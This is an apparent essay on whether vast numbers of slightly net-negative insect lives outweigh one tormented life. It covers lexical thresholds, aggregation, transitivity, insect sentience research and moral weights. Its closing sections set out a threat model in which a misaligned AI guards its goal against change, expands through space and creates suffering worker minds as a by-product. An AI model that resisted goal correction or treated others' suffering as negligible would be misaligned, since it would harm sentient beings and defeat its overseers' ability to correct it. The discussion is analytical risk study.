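He adds that most people already accept one threshold of this kind, because no number of neutral experiences is worse than one slightly unpleasant experience. This shows that a small difference in feeling can make a lexical difference in value. But neutral experiences add up to nothing because each has no value, whereas mild discomfort is bad. A second brain circuit would explain how pain differs from discomfort, but we would still need a reason to think that the faintest activity in it is worse than any amount of activity in the first.

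Some arguments against thresholds reduce a physical stimulus rather than the suffering itself. *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* starts with one person boiled in water at 200 degrees, then moves to 100 people at 199.99 degrees, 10,000 at 199.98, and so on until the water is only mildly uncomfortable. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), Vinding objects that a threshold should apply to how bad an experience is, not to the temperature that causes it, because a small change in temperature might cause a large change in suffering. This is a fair answer to the hot water example, but not to the 110 steps, which reduce the intensity of the suffering directly.

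### Two numbers for each life

A threshold also affects how we add up lives. Mogensen describes a theory called lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two numbers. Roughly, the first measures how the life goes in deep and important respects, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. We add up each number separately across lives and compare the first totals. In the simplest version, the second totals only break ties.

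| | Important | Trivial |
|---|---|---|
| The diffuse case | 0 | −10^32 |
| One life of torment | −1 | 0 |
| An empty universe | 0 | 0 |
| The diffuse case and one excellent life | +1 | −10^32 |

The life of torment has the lowest first number, so it is the worst of the four. The diffuse case is worse than an empty universe because their first numbers are equal and its second number is lower. However, adding one excellent life to the diffuse case makes it better than an empty universe, so the life of a single flourishing person would make up for 10^35 miserable insects.

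In Nebel's version of the theory, a difference in the first column overrides everything else only if it is more than trivial. This makes the theory less extreme, but enough excellent lives would still outweigh the suffering of any number of insects. Someone who adopts a lexical threshold because they care about suffering may not want that result. They could avoid it by saying that no amount of happiness outweighs the insects' suffering either, but that would bring them close to the lexical threshold for whole lives that Mogensen derives.

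### Thresholds without a sharp step

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020), Vinding uses a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to argue that a lexical view does not need an abrupt break between one level of suffering and the next. He imagines that three seconds of torture are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, but that one second is not. In the sequence of a stubbed toe, one second of torture, two seconds and three seconds, enough of each item outweighs the next, but no number of stubbed toes outweighs three seconds of torture.

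This is believable within one mind, since three seconds in a row may be more than three times as bad as one. It is harder to apply across different minds. Suppose three lives of torment are worse than any number of insect lives, but some number *k* of insect lives is at least as bad as one life of torment. If we replace the three lives of torment one at a time with *k* insect lives each, no replacement makes things better. So 3*k* insect lives must be at least as bad as three lives of torment, which contradicts the first assumption.

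Mogensen uses this reasoning in his own argument. It relies on separability, the principle that a comparison between two groups does not depend on who else exists. Vinding's version for whole populations gives up separability because it lets the total badness of mildly bad lives approach a limit as their number grows. Whether it matters that a new planet has insects would then depend on how many insects live elsewhere. Parfit objected that other theories with a similar feature would make research into ancient Egypt relevant to whether we should have children.

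Vinding answers in his 2022 essay that each additional mild pain might add the same amount of badness when we compare mild pains with each other, and add less and less only when we compare them with something more intense. The diffuse case would then be ten billion times as bad as one planet of insects, but both could be less bad than one life of torment. This fits many people's intuitions. It also means that no single number can measure how bad the diffuse case is.

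Broome's point about sequences suggests another way to avoid a fixed threshold. Perhaps one life of torment sets a limit at intensity 5, so that the suffering of enough beings above 5 is worse than that life, but the suffering of any number at or below 5 is not. The 110-step sequence crosses this limit at step 29, where the intensity falls from about 5.2 to 4.7, so the suffering of the 268 million beings at 5.2 could be worse than the one life of torment, but that of any number at 4.7 could not. The limit could be lower if the sequence started from a less terrible life, so intensity 5 would not be a fixed threshold.

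People who rely on the sequence will say that this step is unbelievable. Broome replies that the claim that numbers can make up for every step is equivalent to the conclusion, so anyone who finds the conclusion unbelievable should distrust the claim too. He adds that we easily confuse it with a weaker claim, that for any population there is some reduction, perhaps a tiny one, that numbers can make up for. He is right that we may not be able to tell the two apart by intuition. But we can also consider the steps one at a time, and it is hard to believe that no number of beings at 4.7 could be as bad as 268 million at 5.2.

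Knutsson's idea of using degrees spreads the break over the whole sequence. Each level of suffering could be lexically worse than the next milder one to a degree of 0.01, and these degrees could add up to 1 after a hundred steps. Torment would then be fully lexically worse than the insects' discomfort, but hardly lexically worse than slightly milder torment. *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* rejects this on the grounds that it cannot be vague whether something is infinitely bad. In practice, it is also unclear how many lesser harms we should accept to prevent one that is lexically worse to degree 0.5. This does not matter for comparing the diffuse case with the torment, because they are far enough apart.

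### Thresholds and risk

Bentham's Bulldog also asks us to choose between sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe and taking an almost infinitesimal chance of preventing one torture. Most people would prevent the stubbed toes. But if one torture is worse than any number of stubbed toes, it seems we should always take the chance, and mild suffering would never affect our decisions.

Someone who chooses to prevent the stubbed toes has a different problem. Suppose the chance of torture is 10^-30, and people face the same choice on 10^30 planets with ten billion inhabitants each. If it is right to prevent the stubbed toes on each planet, it should be right to do so on all of them together. That would prevent 10^40 stubbed toes and allow one torture on average, which implies that preventing enough stubbed toes can justify allowing a torture.

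One reply is to ignore any chance below a certain level. This explains the choice on a single planet, but the small chances still add up to one expected torture across all the planets. A defender could say we should consider all the planets together and prevent the torture. But then whether we should spare people on Earth a stubbed toe depends on what people in distant galaxies are deciding, even though neither decision affects the other.

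### Ord's and Gustafsson's objections to negative utilitarianism

Many defenders of thresholds are negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering. Toby Ord objects that people often improve their lives by accepting some suffering for the sake of something good, as when they exercise, work hard to afford nicer food, or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. A blog post, *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, defends this objection. Absolute negative utilitarians, who give no weight to happiness, cannot approve of such trade-offs, and neither can those who always give suffering priority over happiness. But those who believe in a threshold only have to reject trade-offs that involve suffering beyond it.

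The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, by Vinding, replies that exercise also prevents suffering, such as the effects of poor fitness. That may justify going to the gym, but it is a strained explanation of why people run for a bus to see a play. Setting a high threshold for the suffering that takes priority gives a better answer, because running for a bus is not comparable to torture. Ord's objection is therefore more serious for people who count every small discomfort, including the insects', than for people who give absolute priority only to extreme suffering.

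Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, notes that many familiar counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that are just as awkward for classical utilitarianism, so he looks for cases that don't. His "Bliss versus Torture" case compares an outcome containing bliss and a great many pinpricks with another containing torture. If the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, someone who minimises total pain has to choose the torture.

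In a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding points out that many lexical negative utilitarians would choose the pinpricks, because they think torture is worse than any number of them. Gustafsson has a separate counterexample for lexical views, but the pinprick counterexample affects only those who add up mild and severe pain. Classical utilitarians avoid it only because the bliss outweighs the pinpricks. Without the bliss, they too would have to choose the torture if there were enough pinpricks, as Mulgan's mirror image implies.

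### Limited aggregation

Most people would save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches, but would let one person die to save enough others from losing both legs. Supporters of limited aggregation accept both judgements. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, which Schönherr describes, we should add up people's claims to help only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Losing both legs is bad enough to be counted against a death, but a headache is too minor.

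Voorhoeve justifies this by arguing that it would be wrong to cure your own headache instead of saving a stranger's life, so you cannot complain if someone else ignores your headache when a life is at stake. Schönherr replies that this shows only that your claim should not win outright. It might still deserve a very small weight, as if we decided by tossing a coin heavily biased towards saving the stranger, and enough small weights could add up.

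Patrick Tomlin's two-stage case raises another problem. One group contains a dying person, and another contains ten people facing severe impairment. If the death has a weight of 95 and each severe impairment has a weight of 10, we should save the second group, because its harms total 100.

Next, ten people facing mild impairment, each with a weight of 1, join each group. Those who join the dying person count because mild impairment is close enough to the severe impairment on the other side, but those who join the severely impaired group do not, because the other side contains a death. The dying person's group now totals 105 and the other group 100, so these equal additions have reversed the decision and we should save the dying person's group.

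We can avoid this by drawing a fixed line and never counting harms below it against harms above it. In Tomlin's case, mild impairment would then count either on both sides or on neither. But a fixed line brings back the problem with sharp thresholds, since one harm just above it would outweigh a billion harms just below it.

Some supporters of limited aggregation apply it only to what we should do, not to which outcome is worse. They could agree that the diffuse case is worse than one life of torment and still say that we should prevent the torment. If nobody faces anything more serious than the insects' discomfort, these supporters can add up the insects' claims in full. On this view, preventing the diffuse case could be very important, but it would not justify letting even one being be tortured.

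### Denying transitivity

Temkin and Stuart Rachels respond to sequences like this by denying transitivity. We could then accept that each of the 110 steps makes things worse without accepting that the mild discomfort at the end is worse than the torment at the start. Rachels (1998) offers counterexamples to transitivity involving bad headaches and long periods of pain.

Some ways of comparing outcomes produce such cycles. One is to call an outcome worse than another if it is worse in at least two of three respects: how many beings suffer, how intensely, and for how long.

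| Outcome | Number | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Largest | Lowest | Middle |
| B | Middle | Highest | Shortest |
| C | Smallest | Middle | Longest |

Suppose one outcome is worse than another if it is worse in at least two of number, intensity and duration. If A is worse than B in number and duration, B is worse than C in number and intensity, and C is worse than A in intensity and duration, then the three outcomes form a cycle. The rule is crude because it ignores the size of the differences, but it shows that a cycle can arise without a mistake in reasoning.

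The usual objection is that people with such preferences would pay to end up where they started. Someone who starts with the one tormented being would pay a penny to exchange it for the mild discomfort at step 110, then another to go back to step 109, which they think is less bad, and so on. After 111 trades, they would be back at the torment and 111 pennies poorer. They could avoid this by refusing one of the trades because of the trades they had already made or expected to make. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to believe that such facts should affect which of two outcomes we choose.

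Most philosophers keep transitivity. Mogensen says that he cannot seriously consider giving it up, and Broome has argued that it follows from the meaning of "better than". Temkin and Rachels would presumably answer that it is just as hard to believe that any amount of mild discomfort could be worse than torture.

Giving up transitivity does not remove the sharp step either, as Theron Pummer has argued. If we compare each stage of the sequence directly with the one tormented being, two beings at 90 are worse, but on this view the crowd at step 110 is not. Somewhere in between, a stage that is worse than the torment must be followed by one that is not, even though the second has twice as many beings, each only a tenth better off.

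## Are insect lives bad, and how much do they count?

The diffuse case assumes that each insect's life is worth −0.001. For that to be true, insects must be able to feel, their lives must contain more bad than good, and their experiences must count for a certain amount compared with ours. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A bee might feel a lot of pain and still have a life worth living, and a fly's life might be miserable but matter very little because its experiences are faint.

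### Do insects feel anything?

Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, distinguish pain, an unpleasant experience, from nociception, the unconscious process of detecting and avoiding harm. A fly that jumps off a hot surface shows nociception, but the jump doesn't show whether it felt pain. Since a fly can't describe its experience, researchers look for responses that are hard to explain as reflexes.

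Many researchers now use eight criteria that Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up in 2021. Four concern the nervous system: whether the animal has nociceptors (nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli), whether it has brain regions that combine information from several senses, whether the two are connected, and whether painkillers or similar chemicals change its response to harm. The other four concern behaviour: whether the animal weighs harm against reward, protects or tends an injured body part, learns to avoid what has harmed it, and seeks out painkillers when injured.

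Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied these criteria to adults and juveniles of six insect orders, the only ones with enough research to assess. Two later experiments each added a criterion:

| Insects | Criteria met by adults in 2022 | Later addition | Juveniles in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | | 3–4 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | | 3–4 |
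| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | A fifth, from bumblebees | Fewer than 3 |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3–4 | A fifth, from house crickets | Fewer than 3 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3–4 | | 3–4, just before pupation |
| Beetles | Fewer than 3 | | Fewer than 3 |

The low numbers mostly reflect a lack of research. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, and *Short research summary*, a post by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, explains that a low confidence rating means only that the question is unsettled. Some animals do fail a criterion, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped every connection between its 302 neurons, so they can be fairly sure that it has no brain region of the required kind.

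Gibbons and colleagues call meeting six criteria "strong evidence" of pain. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework for animal sentience*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) explain that the criteria are meant to show when it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of pain, not when pain is more likely than not. Unconscious people meet several of the criteria, and rats protect their injuries even after surgeons have disconnected the higher parts of their brains. Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five by noting that the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds in 1970, when birds clearly met only three of the eight criteria. This is a good argument for caution about insects, but it doesn't make insect pain any more probable.

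One of the clearest experiments was on crickets. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, Thomas White and colleagues touched one antenna of each of 80 adult house crickets, half of them male, with a soldering iron at 65°C for five seconds. Each cricket also went through a trial with a cold iron and one with no iron, and the order of the three trials was random. Observers who didn't know which trial they were watching scored ten minutes of film. Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna after the hot iron as after the cold one, and they groomed it for about four times as long as after the trial with no iron. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, the preprint of the study, adds that the effect was the same in both sexes and in more and less stressful surroundings. ScienceAlert reports that crickets now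 meet five criteria.

*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* describes a similar experiment and concludes that the bees' self-protective behaviour requires the brain, so it is less likely to be a simple reflex.

Lasting effects of an injury are also hard to explain as reflexes. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026, *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*) anaesthetised adult black garden ants, then cut off or burned the end of one leg, or only handled the ant. Four days later, they put the ants on a plate that slowly grew hotter. Uninjured ants began to speed up at 38°C, but ants with an amputation did so at 36°C. The amputation seemed to make mild heat bother them more, as nerve damage does in some people.

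The results were mixed, however. There was no such difference after one day. Burned ants sped up later than uninjured ones, although they too were more sensitive after four days as measured by time spent moving. Vorjans and colleagues also looked for stronger reactions to heat that was already harmful, and found them only in ants with amputations within the first day. Earlier work on adult fruit flies was clearer. After losing a leg, the flies were oversensitive to heat for three weeks, and flies without heads could not complete the escape response. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* likewise traces both quick escape and longer-lasting avoidance to signals that travel up towards the fly's brain.

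To judge whether insects have good or bad lives, we also need to know whether they feel anything pleasant. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes bumblebees that had learned to expect sugar water at a blue target and nothing at a green one. When the target was turquoise, bees that had just received a surprise drop of sugar flew to it faster than the others, as if they were more optimistic. The effect depended on dopamine, which is also involved in reward in mammals. Bumblebees, especially young ones, also repeatedly roll small balls for no reward, and some fruit flies seem to enjoy riding a carousel. *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025) reports that a positive state can spread from one bee to another.

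Chittka and colleagues think such findings make it increasingly probable that insects have some kind of experience, but they also give a reason for caution. Animals that repeatedly receive shocks they can't escape often stop trying to escape, even once they can. Cockroaches do this even without their heads, so behavior that looks like despair may not be evidence of it.

The evidence is good enough to take insect pain seriously, but it doesn't settle whether insects feel pain. A commenter on *Short research summary* recalls that in 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave 10% and 25% as probabilities that fruit flies are conscious, with the higher figure closer to his own view. Several of these experiments are more recent, so someone using his approach might now choose a higher figure. In *Breaking News* (2026), the philosopher Walter Veit describes an open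 letter in which he and 125 others asked British ministers for a regular process to review such evidence. British law has recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient since 2022, but not insects.

Most of this research is on adult insects, but most insects die before adulthood. The experiments also don't cover mites and springtails, which make up most of the 10^19 small soil animals that the diffuse case is based on.

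### The argument from early death

The usual reason for thinking that insect lives are bad is that so many are short. Rethink Priorities' *Insect herbivores, life history and wild animal welfare* cites a survey of insects in which females typically laid 138 eggs over a lifetime. If the population is stable, about two of these offspring will survive to breed, and the rest will die before they can.

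*The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) argues that an animal that dies within days or weeks of birth has little time to experience enough happiness to outweigh a painful death. Since nearly all animals are small creatures of this kind, Tomasik concludes that suffering probably exceeds happiness in nature. He recognises that the argument depends on when young animals begin to feel. In the species that Rethink Priorities discusses, about 30% of eggs never become larvae, and if eggs feel nothing, lives that end at that stage are neither good nor bad.

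The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same conclusion in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), using a model of how enjoyment and suffering might evolve. In a simplified version, for every animal that reproduces and feels enjoyment of intensity *E*, *n* animals fail and feel suffering of intensity *S*. The gap between the two, *E* + *S*, must be a certain size to motivate the animals. Feelings use resources, and intense ones use disproportionately more, so assume that the resources a feeling uses equal its intensity raised to some power *a* greater than 1.

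Suffering is the more expensive of the two to provide, because *n* animals suffer for every one that enjoys itself. Evolution therefore saves resources by making success very pleasant and failure only mildly unpleasant. The cheapest combination is

*E* = *n*^(1/(*a* − 1)) × *S*

Total enjoyment is *E*, and total suffering is *n* × *S*. If 99 animals fail for each one that succeeds, the result depends entirely on *a*:

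| Power *a* | Enjoyment of a success compared with suffering of a failure | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9,801 times as intense | Enjoyment is 99 times suffering |
| 2 | 99 times as intense | They are equal |
| 3 | About 10 times as intense | Suffering is about 10 times enjoyment |

Ng had assumed only that intense feelings use disproportionately more of an animal's resources and that enjoyment and suffering follow the same rule. All three rows meet those conditions, so the conditions alone don't show that suffering exceeds enjoyment. Zach Groff and Ng corrected the mistake in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). They concluded that the model doesn't settle which is greater, and that a higher rate of failure can make average welfare better or worse, depending on the species.

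Even the corrected model may describe real animals poorly. In *Fitness Considerations Regarding the Suffering of Short-Lived Animals*, Tomasik doubts that evolution would minimise the resources that feelings use across a whole population, including the losers, since natural selection favours efficiency in the winners. Groff has also called the argument very speculative. Without the model, Tomasik's simpler argument remains, which depends on how bad an insect's death is compared with the rest of its life.

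### How insects die

Predators often kill quickly. Rethink Priorities cites a video study in which ladybirds ate 20 to 60 aphids an hour, so each aphid died within a few minutes. At the other extreme, a spider that specialises in large prey might take about five hours to kill its prey. If the victim is three weeks old, dying takes up 0.007% to 1% of its life.

Parasitoids kill their hosts much more slowly. They are insects, many of them wasps, whose young grow in or on another insect and eventually kill it. Some let the host keep feeding and growing while they eat it. Rethink Priorities estimates that a caterpillar might spend ten days like this, about 40% of its life of just over three weeks. It's unclear whether the caterpillar feels pain during this, because parasitoids can greatly alter their hosts' behaviour.

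To see how much the manner of death matters, suppose that the rest of the insect's life is mildly pleasant. We can then work out how intense the pain of dying would have to be, compared with that pleasure, to cancel it out:

| Cause of death | Share of life spent dying | Pain needed to cancel out the pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | 0.007% | About 14,000 times as intense |
| Slow-eating spider | 1% | About 100 times as intense |
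| Parasitoid | 40% | 1.5 times as intense |

A caterpillar with a parasitoid therefore probably has a bad life if it feels pain throughout, whereas an aphid eaten by a ladybird could easily have a good one. Both kinds of death are common. In one large dataset on plant-eating insects, natural enemies (predators, parasitoids and diseases) caused 48% of juvenile deaths and weather caused 11%. In a second study, parasitoids killed about 4% of all individuals and predators about 1%.

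The length of each life stage matters too. Some adult mayflies live for only a few hours, but they may have spent up to two years as nymphs. Butterflies and moths in temperate regions also tend to spend most of their lives as juveniles, while beetles tend to live longest as adults. Rethink Priorities reports that lifespans under 20 days seem fairly rare, but this describes how long members of a species can live, not how soon most of their young die.

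Survival varies just as widely. About half of olive fruit fly eggs usually reach adulthood, but fewer than 5% of cabbage root fly eggs do. Insects that feed inside leaves and stems have shelter, plenty of food and fewer predators, and Rethink Priorities thinks that in some such groups most individuals quite likely have very good lives. It concludes that many offspring, high mortality and short lives aren't enough to tell us whether a species' lives are good or bad. That seems right, because the life-history argument shows that enormous numbers of animals die early, but we would also need to know what those deaths, and the days before them, feel like.

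### Might short-lived animals feel less pain?

A human who breaks a leg may lose decades of having and raising children. An insect that will die next week anyway has much less to lose, so natural selection should make it more willing to risk injury for food or a mate. Tomasik gives the example of Brazilian fig wasps, which live for only a day or two as adults and fight to the death over figs to lay their eggs in. Perhaps such animals feel less fear and pain than we do, which might also explain why some insects seem untroubled by a broken leg.

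The same reasoning applies to animals that are unlikely to breed. If only one in ten young adults will reproduce, an animal that finds a mate in a dangerous place should take the risk, because it may not get another chance. So high mortality means more deaths, but it might also make each death less painful.

But as Tomasik points out, recklessness shows only how an animal's pain compares with its own pleasure. An insect that risks its life to mate might feel little pain, or it might feel as much pain as we do and far more pleasure. If its pain is as strong as ours, its recklessness could make it suffer more, because it gets hurt more often. Carl Shulman finds weaker pain more plausible, arguing that a simple animal needs fewer gradations of feeling and so can make do with mild ones. Others argue instead that an animal with only a few levels of pain will reach the worst of them more easily.

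An animal can't learn from its own death, so natural selection doesn't directly limit how much dying hurts. It doesn't directly favor painful deaths either, but injuries that often lead to death hurt because an animal that avoids them is more likely to survive. Tomasik adds that even if each death were much less painful for an insect than for a larger animal, insect deaths could still involve more pain in total because insects have so many more offspring.

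Experiments also provide evidence that insect pain is not very weak. Fruit flies quickly learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, and the ants in Vorjans and colleagues' experiment remained more sensitive to heat four days after an injury. Ants are among the animals in which we might have expected pain to be weak, because self-sacrifice is common in their colonies.

### Can anyone judge whether a life is net negative?

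In 2025 and 2026, people concerned with wild animals argued at length online about whether most insect lives are bad. Those who said yes asked readers to imagine waking up in a world full of monsters, always hungry and too hot or too cold, and dying painfully after a week. Few people would choose such a life. Critics replied that readers were imagining how a human would feel as an insect. A human would dread the monsters and grieve for lost years, but an insect probably does neither.

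One critic argued that violent deaths may be less painful than they look, and that nobody has the data to say how much of an insect's life dying takes up. When he was hit by a car at fourteen, he fractured three vertebrae and suffered a nearly fatal lung injury, but felt no pain before a doctor sedated him. Others answered that researchers can investigate both points, for example by measuring the painkilling chemicals that an injured body releases. They are right that a single accident proves little, but the evidence that these deaths are agonising is also weak, because it often relies on how an animal's struggles look to us.

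Insects' efforts to stay alive don't show that their lives are good for them, though some have argued that they do. An animal that tried to avoid death only when it was happy would leave fewer descendants than one that always tried, so we should expect even a miserable insect to flee from a spider.

Two participants disagreed about how to weigh pain against healthy life even in humans. One treated a second of excruciating pain as bad enough to cancel out 24 hours of healthy life, while the other said he would accept ten minutes of such pain for those 24 hours. Their exchange rates differ by a factor of 600. Suppose an insect lives in good health for three weeks, then dies over two minutes in excruciating pain, and that both the life and the death feel to it as they would to a human. At the first rate, those two minutes cancel out 120 days of healthy life, so the insect's life is clearly net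 negative. At the second, they cancel out about five hours, so its life is clearly good. The two participants could therefore know everything about the insect's experiences and still disagree about whether its life was good overall.

Tomasik adds that even if an animal's feelings perfectly tracked its chances of reproducing, we still wouldn't know where the zero point between pleasure and pain was. Hunger can drive an animal to eat as effectively as the pleasure of food can. An insect could therefore behave the same way whether its whole life consisted of stronger and weaker pleasures or of stronger and weaker pains.

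Some judgements are still possible. If a caterpillar can suffer and spends 40% of its life in agony, it almost certainly has a bad life at any reasonable exchange rate. Lives close to zero are the hardest to judge, and the lives in the diffuse case are by definition only slightly below it. Several participants said they didn't know the sign, and one put the chance that a random wild invertebrate has a net negative life at roughly 50%. Veit and the philosopher Heather Browning have also given reasons to doubt that a painful death outweighs the good experiences in most wild animals' lives. On present evidence, a figure near 50% seems reasonable for insects as a whole, though not for every species.

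### How much does an insect count?

An animal's moral weight is how much its welfare counts compared with a human's. One simple approach bases it on the number of neurons:

weight = (neurons in the animal ÷ neurons in a human)^exponent

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 1.4 × 10^5 neurons (Dorkenwald et al., 2024). A human brain has an estimated 8.6 × 10^10 (Azevedo et al., 2009), or roughly 600,000 times as many. If an animal's moral weight is proportional to its neuron count raised to some exponent, then with an exponent of 0, a fly counts as much as a human. With an exponent of 1, it counts about 1/600,000 as much, and with an exponent of 2, its weight relative to a human's is the square of that fraction.

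So far, the value of −0.001 has been on a scale common to all beings, so it already included any difference in weight. To see the effect of the exponent, suppose instead that each insect's life is at −0.001 on the insect's own scale, and then multiply by its weight:

| Exponent | Weight of a fruit fly | Total for 10^35 insects | Compared with the concentrated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −10^32 | Equally bad |
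| 1 | 1.6 × 10^−6 | −1.6 × 10^26 | About a 600,000th as bad |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10^−12 | −2.6 × 10^20 | About a 400-billionth as bad |

If every human who has ever lived had been as badly off as the minds in the concentrated case, even the lowest of these totals would be 26 million times their combined suffering. The exponent would have to exceed 5 for all 10^35 insects together to matter less than one tormented human-like mind.

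Counting insects can make Earth's past suffering so large that a dictator's torment of 10^20 human-like digital minds would not be an s-risk. A high exponent also removes this awkward result. With an exponent of 2, the insects' total shrinks to about −10^13, so the torment, at −10^22, would easily be an s-risk.

Nobody knows which exponent is right. One argument for a higher exponent is that a larger brain has more room for whatever produces feelings. Tomasik also thinks that the importance of a region within a single brain might be roughly proportional to its size. But a fly's eyesight is not 600,000 times worse than ours, so pain may not need many neurons either, and a large brain might even use some of its extra neurons to dampen pain. Rethink Priorities, in a separate project on moral weights that considers behaviour as well as brains, estimates that insects may feel pain a few per cent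 as intensely as humans do. A weight of 1% for a fruit fly would correspond to an exponent of only about a third.

Taking an average doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on whether we measure flies in humans or humans in flies. If we give each of the three exponents an equal chance, a fly's average weight is about a third of a human's, nearly all of it from the exponent of 0. But we could equally well calculate how many flies a human is worth. The three answers are then 1, about 600,000 and about 400 billion, which average about 130 billion. With the same probabilities, the first method makes the diffuse case a third as bad as the concentrated case, and the second makes it less than a hundred-billionth as bad. This is a version of the two envelopes problem.

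Vasco Grilo, who writes about comparing welfare across species, finds a similarly wide range for animals that exist now. He considers how the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell, which mainly save human lives, affect ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes in the soil by changing land use. As the exponent rises from 0 to 2, the effect on these animals falls from about 11 billion times the benefit to humans to about a hundred-thousandth of it. With an exponent of 1, which he prefers, the effect is about 40 times the benefit.

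Grilo's range covers 15 orders of magnitude, compared with fewer than 12 for the diffuse case, mainly because many soil animals have far fewer neurons than a fruit fly. A soil mite has roughly 2,750 neurons. If the animals in the diffuse case were mites, the total would be about −3 × 10^24 with an exponent of 1 and −10^17 with an exponent of 2.

### Getting the sign wrong and getting the weight wrong

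Doubts about whether insects feel reduce the expected total by a modest amount. If there is a 25% chance that they do, the expected total for the diffuse case is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The choice of exponent can reduce it by a factor of hundreds of billions. But if the insects' lives turn out to be slightly good instead of slightly bad, the total becomes positive:

| Exponent | Each life at −0.001 | Each life at +0.001 |
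|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10^32 | +10^32 |
| 1 | −1.6 × 10^26 | +1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | −2.6 × 10^20 | +2.6 × 10^20 |

Someone who adds up all good and bad lives would misjudge only how much the diffuse case matters if they were wrong about how much insects count, but they would mistake a catastrophe for a benefit if they were wrong about whether insect lives are good or bad. Whatever the exponent, they should try to prevent the futures in the left-hand column and bring about those in the right-hand column.

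The weight given to insects matters more if other beings share the future. Suppose there are also 10^30 happy humans with lives worth +1 each. With an exponent of 0, the insects' suffering is 100 times as great as the humans' happiness. With an exponent of 1, the humans' happiness is about 6,000 times as great as the insects' suffering, and the future as a whole is very good.

Being unsure whether insect lives are good or bad also brings the expected total closer to zero. If there is a 60% chance that each life is worth −0.001 and a 40% chance that it is worth +0.001, the expected value of a life is −0.0002, and the expected total with an exponent of 0 is −2 × 10^31. If the chances are equal, the expected total is zero. Someone who thinks that happy lives can't make up for miserable ones would not let the two possibilities cancel out, so a 50% chance of 10^35 slightly bad lives would still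 be an expected loss of 5 × 10^31 to them, and a good reason not to spread insects to other planets.

Insect lives could be good on average even if a great many of them are bad. Suppose that out of every 100 insects that hatch, 98 die young with lives worth −0.002 each, while two reach adulthood and have lives worth +0.148 each. The average is +0.001, so the total value of 10^35 insect lives is +10^32. But 9.8 × 10^34 of those lives are net negative, with a combined value of about −2 × 10^32, which is twice as bad as the original diffuse case.

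## How an AI indifferent to suffering could create vast numbers of minor minds

Something like the diffuse case, with its 10^35 slightly net negative insect lives, could come about without anyone wanting it. A misaligned AI could produce it as a by-product (an incidental s-risk) in four steps:

1. The AI has a goal that it can achieve more fully with more energy and materials.
2. It expands into space to get them.
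3. It builds or simulates whatever serves the goal.
4. Some of the things it builds or simulates can feel, and their lives are slightly worse than nothing.

The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, as many as possible. Each new star system gives it more metal and energy, so it always has a reason to settle another. It would also try to keep its goal from changing, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. DiGiovanni argues that such an AI could therefore lock in a state of the world for a very long time. If it started out indifferent to suffering, it would probably stay that way.

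Tomasik argues that an AI filling a galaxy with paperclips could cause suffering even though paperclips feel nothing, because it would also need robots to run its mines and factories, engineers to design them, and scientific experiments, some perhaps on sentient creatures. He thinks an AI too limited to need any of these could hardly take over from humanity. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, add that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goal even slightly.

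An AI indifferent to suffering might not create vast numbers of minor minds, because it might have little reason to settle the galaxy. This would be true of an AI that could achieve its goal with the resources of one planet, or one that only carries out tasks people give it.

### Workers that can feel

A suffering subroutine is a component or subagent that suffers within a larger computing system. Tomasik coined the phrase in 2011, two years after Carl Shulman suggested to him that such components might matter morally. He recounts this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), an imaginary conversation between himself and a sceptic.

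Pain makes animals avoid damage and learn from it. Sotala and Gloor suggest that since evolution produced this solution, it may be the simplest one available, and an AI might use it to control worker robots or programs without bodies. Humans also evolved empathy, which limits how badly we treat each other, but the reasons empathy was useful to our ancestors might not apply to an AI with no rivals.

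They give three conditions under which an AI might create such workers in large numbers:

- **Concern limited to humans.** People succeed in giving the AI their values, but those values cover only humans or sufficiently human-like minds.
- **Indifference.** The attempt to give it human values fails, and it sees nothing bad in suffering as such.
- **Speed above welfare.** The AI is a classical utilitarian and would prefer its workers not to suffer, but redesigning them would delay the creation of happy lives.

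The third condition relies on Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Suppose that the AI needs 10^21 workers with lives worth −0.001 each, where a happy life is worth 1, and that designing workers that don't suffer would take a day. The workers' suffering would total −10^18, but a day's delay would lose about 8.6 × 10^18 happy lives, so the AI would build the suffering workers.

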